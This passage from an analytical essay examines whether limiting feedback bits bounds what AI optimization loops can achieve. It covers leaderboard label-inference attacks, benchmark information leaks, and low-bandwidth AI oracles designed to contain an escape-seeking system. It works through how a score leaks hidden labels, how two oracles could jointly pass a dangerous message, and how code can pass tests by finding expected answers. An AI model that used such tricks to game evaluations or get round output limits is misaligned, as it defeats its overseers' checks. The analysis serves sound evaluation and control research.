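Someone who wants the labels more than a good score can enter 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the entry gave them probabilities of 1/3, 3/4, 5/6, 1/8 and 11/12. Their product is 165/6,912, and the score is 0.747. The denominator is always 6,912, so the entrant can work back from the score to 165. The only prime factorization of 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, which shows that the second, third and fifth labels are 1. The entry is a poor prediction because it rates 1 as the more likely label for every item.

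*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method and proves that one score reveals any number of labels if the score has unlimited precision. With limited precision, the entrant needs more scores. Adding noise doesn't necessarily protect the labels, because the paper also gives methods that recover every label as long as the noise stays below a known size. So anyone who relies on a limit of 20 scores also has to specify how many digits each score has.

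*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, restricts how often competitors submit entries and, to some extent, how precise the scores are. Competitors can adapt to any such limit. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) considers an attacker with 120 submissions, who can use them on many variables for a few rounds or on a few variables for many rounds. It reports that, for any fixed number of submissions, one combination of variables and rounds works best.

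People can also pass details of an outcome to the optimizer, and this channel is easy to overlook. Suppose a generator receives only the word "failed" for its shipping program, but a developer reads the full log and adds a warning to the prompt that some weight fields are empty. The generator has then received the most useful fact in the log without receiving the log itself.

Something similar happened in the protein project, where nobody was trying to keep the loop weak. In the early rounds, the data file sent back to GPT-5 contained only the amount of protein from each mixture. But the staff also read the model's notebook entries. The model suggested more than 20 new ingredients, the staff bought the ones they could find, and several ended up in the best mixtures. A count of the results sent back to the model would not include the notebook entries or the new ingredients.

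Information can also carry over from one run to the next. The ARC-AGI-1 benchmark uses visual puzzles to test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. If each score was a whole number from 0 to 100, the scores could carry up to about 66,000 bits in total. Chollet and colleagues call the risk substantial, because competitors can infer things about the puzzles by altering their entries and seeing how the scores change, but they don't show that this happened. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes such repeated scoring as a slow information leak.

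Limiting each team's trials would not stop this leak. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, or only about ten each. But the winning teams published their code, so the next year's teams can start from what the winners learned.

The same applies to a single company that runs a loop twice. If the second run starts with the first run's best design, or with a model trained on the first run's logs, its blind success probability starts higher. In the harness experiments, the agent consulted more than 20 earlier candidates in each round of the most demanding search. If Lee and colleagues gave the folder of records from that search to a new one, the trial count would start at zero, but the agent would have millions of tokens of results to read.

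The remedy is to keep one budget for all the runs and measure it from the original blind success probability. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for max-information, a stricter measure based on the most revealing case, limits on separate steps combine into a limit on the whole sequence, and later use of the results cannot raise that limit.

### What the generator already knows

A limit on feedback does not reduce the blind success probability, so a generator that already has a working design can submit it on the first trial.

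GPT-5 designed its first 7,502 mixtures without any results or examples. Later, before the staff gave it the best published study on the subject, it noted that one group of ingredients made up much of the cost and suggested cheaper substances from which the mixture could make or renew them. Some of these substances were critical to the savings in that study. The model may have reasoned its way to the suggestion or remembered related papers from its training, but the difference doesn't matter for a limit on trials.

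Checking that the blind success probability is low takes far more tests than the loop itself. Suppose an auditor gives a generator 1,000 comparable tasks, allows one blind attempt at each, and sees no successes. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, nine pass/fail marks are enough to raise the upper bound on the chance of success to 1. To show that 20 pass/fail trials keep that chance below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 million blind failures in a row. Even those would not show how often the best blind choice succeeds if the generator usually starts with something worse.

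A bank knows the probability of guessing a PIN without running any tests, because it draws the PIN at random. The same is true of encryption keys and randomly generated test answers. A company that assumes a probability of 2^-40 for a working enzyme is guessing, because the set of working enzymes wasn't drawn at random. It also needs a new guess when it replaces its generator with a newer model.

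### The price of withholding the log

The simplest way to restore the bound is to withhold the log from the generator and return only a coarse score. This makes the loop weaker at everything, including its intended work. In the harness ablation, an agent that saw only code and scores did little better than one that made independent attempts. A loop that gets less information from each trial may also need more trials. If the tests are dangerous or expensive, finding a faulty line with ten tests that each halve the search can be worse than running one test that returns a stack trace.

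If the system doesn't save the log, people can't read it either. Suppose a loop adjusts the settings of a chemical reactor, and one trial ends with a burst pipe. If the record contains only the word "failed", the engineers can't tell whether the settings were dangerous or a valve had stuck. Without logs, people also can't tell whether earlier passes were genuine, because a program that passes its tests by finding the expected answers on the test machine gets the same mark as one that works.

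A better arrangement is to save the full record for people and give the generator only the score. Lee and colleagues did this with their final test results, which the agent never saw during the search. They also point out that some kinds of cheating, such as a rule that assigns a fixed answer to a particular case, are visible in the code.

This is only a partial answer, because people who read the record may act on it. For example, after GPT-5 wrote in its early notebook entries that repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, the staff changed several stock solutions to make the robots' measurements more accurate. Repairs like this don't break the bound if the generator still receives only the marks, because there are no more possible sequences of marks than before. New ingredients can break it, because they change which designs the loop can deliver.

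The company can include people's decisions in the count by restricting their options. If a supervisor must choose one of eight prepared instructions after each trial, each choice adds at most 3 bits. If she may write freely, even 100 letters and spaces can form 27^100 different messages, so one message could add about 475 bits. She is unlikely to use anything close to that, but the company can't show this by counting possible messages.

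An evaluator can also keep a fairly fine score and report less of it. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard releases a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Under Blum and Hardt's rule, the reported grade in the 20 trials graded from 0 to 7 can only stay the same or rise. That leaves 888,030 possible histories, or 19.8 bits instead of 60. The ceiling on success is then about one in 1.2 million, slightly lower than with 20 pass/fail marks. The generator still gets feedback on when it has made progress and by how much, but not on whether a failed attempt came close or fell far short. The full grades can go to people who don't choose candidates.

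Thresholdout, a method Dwork and colleagues designed for checking conclusions against a holdout set, also limits how much detail the researcher gets. If the holdout set agrees with the researcher's own data, the method only confirms that they agree. If they disagree, which signals that something has gone wrong, it returns a number with random noise added. The total information released stays under control as long as disagreements aren't too frequent.

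### Limiting what an AI may answer

Some proposals for AI safety limit the bits that come out of a system instead of the bits that go in. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume it is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people believe are safe. At the extreme, the list is only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

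That length plays the same role as the blind success probability. The arrangement's safety depends on it, and nobody knows how to measure it for a very capable system.

The oracle proposal has its own version of the carry-over problem. Suppose its designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles might each deliver half of a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to verify each answer and settle its reward before asking the next question. They also require that the system optimize only the reward for its current answer.

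Limiting a system's output and limiting its feedback protect against different things. An oracle that can only answer yes or no may have read any number of logs, while a generator that receives one bit per trial can still submit a million-line program. Limiting the feedback does not make such a program safe to run.

Both limits make the system less useful. *Contest*, which announced a $1,000 prize for good questions to ask an oracle, acknowledges that users of these designs can't ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms.

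### How close do real loops come?

Even if the arithmetic is right, a limit on trials may still be good enough in practice. Real results are noisy, trials are expensive, and language models often make poor use of what they read. An optimization loop that could in theory extract 8,000 bits from a log may extract only three.

Good evidence supports this view. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among the entries to a Kaggle competition, and the leaderboard's errors were mostly within the range expected from chance. Chollet and colleagues report that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% to about 34% over three contests that used the same hidden puzzles. The gene and protein studies also found models that gained little or nothing from laboratory results.

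But in a second experiment, Blum and Hardt deliberately attacked the leaderboard, and the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell rapidly as the number of submissions grew. Ordinary competitors were trying to build good predictors, so their entries revealed little about the hidden labels. The ceiling describes what an entrant could do by trying to extract those labels, as a capable generator might.

Noise limits how much information a trial can give if it comes from the test itself and nobody can reduce it. A pass/fail mark that is sometimes wrong gives less than one bit, whoever reads it. But people in laboratories are always trying to reduce noise. In the protein project, the typical variation between repeats fell to 17% after the changes to the stock solutions. Cost is an even weaker protection, because it limits how many trials a loop gets, not how much information each one returns.

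Poor use of feedback is a finding about particular models with particular prompts and tools, not a bound. In the protein-assay study, repeated advice from Claude Opus 5 brought no detectable benefit over a single recommendation, but the measurements contained useful information that the model had missed. After the experiment, Zeng and Luo used 672 randomly chosen measurements to select the predictor's settings automatically, which raised the ranking score by 0.072 over the default settings and helped in 32 of the 36 assays. The language model's own changes had raised the score by 0.056 with the same number of randomly chosen measurements.

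Results also depended on the model, even with the same number of trials. In a version of the test that didn't list the allowed settings, Opus 5 scored 0.035 higher than Claude Sonnet 5. Some of that gap came from replies that the program rejected, so it doesn't only reflect how well the models understood the feedback. In the Cell Painting study, upgrading from one version of Sonnet to the next greatly increased the benefit of true results, with no change in the number of rounds.

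The protein project is less useful as evidence for either side. Its cost per gram fell in every round and ended at $422, 40% below the best published figure of $698. But between rounds the staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and from the fourth round they gave the model internet access, the published study and much more detailed data. Smith and colleagues did not run a version of the loop without feedback, so nobody can say how much of the saving came from what the model learned.

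A company could still rely on its generator being poor at using feedback if it measured this on its own task, with the same logs and tools, while trying hard to get the best performance from the model. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the record of each trial. The ceiling of 2^*T* for pass/fail marks doesn't require this measurement, but it still depends on the blind success probability, which a new model can raise.
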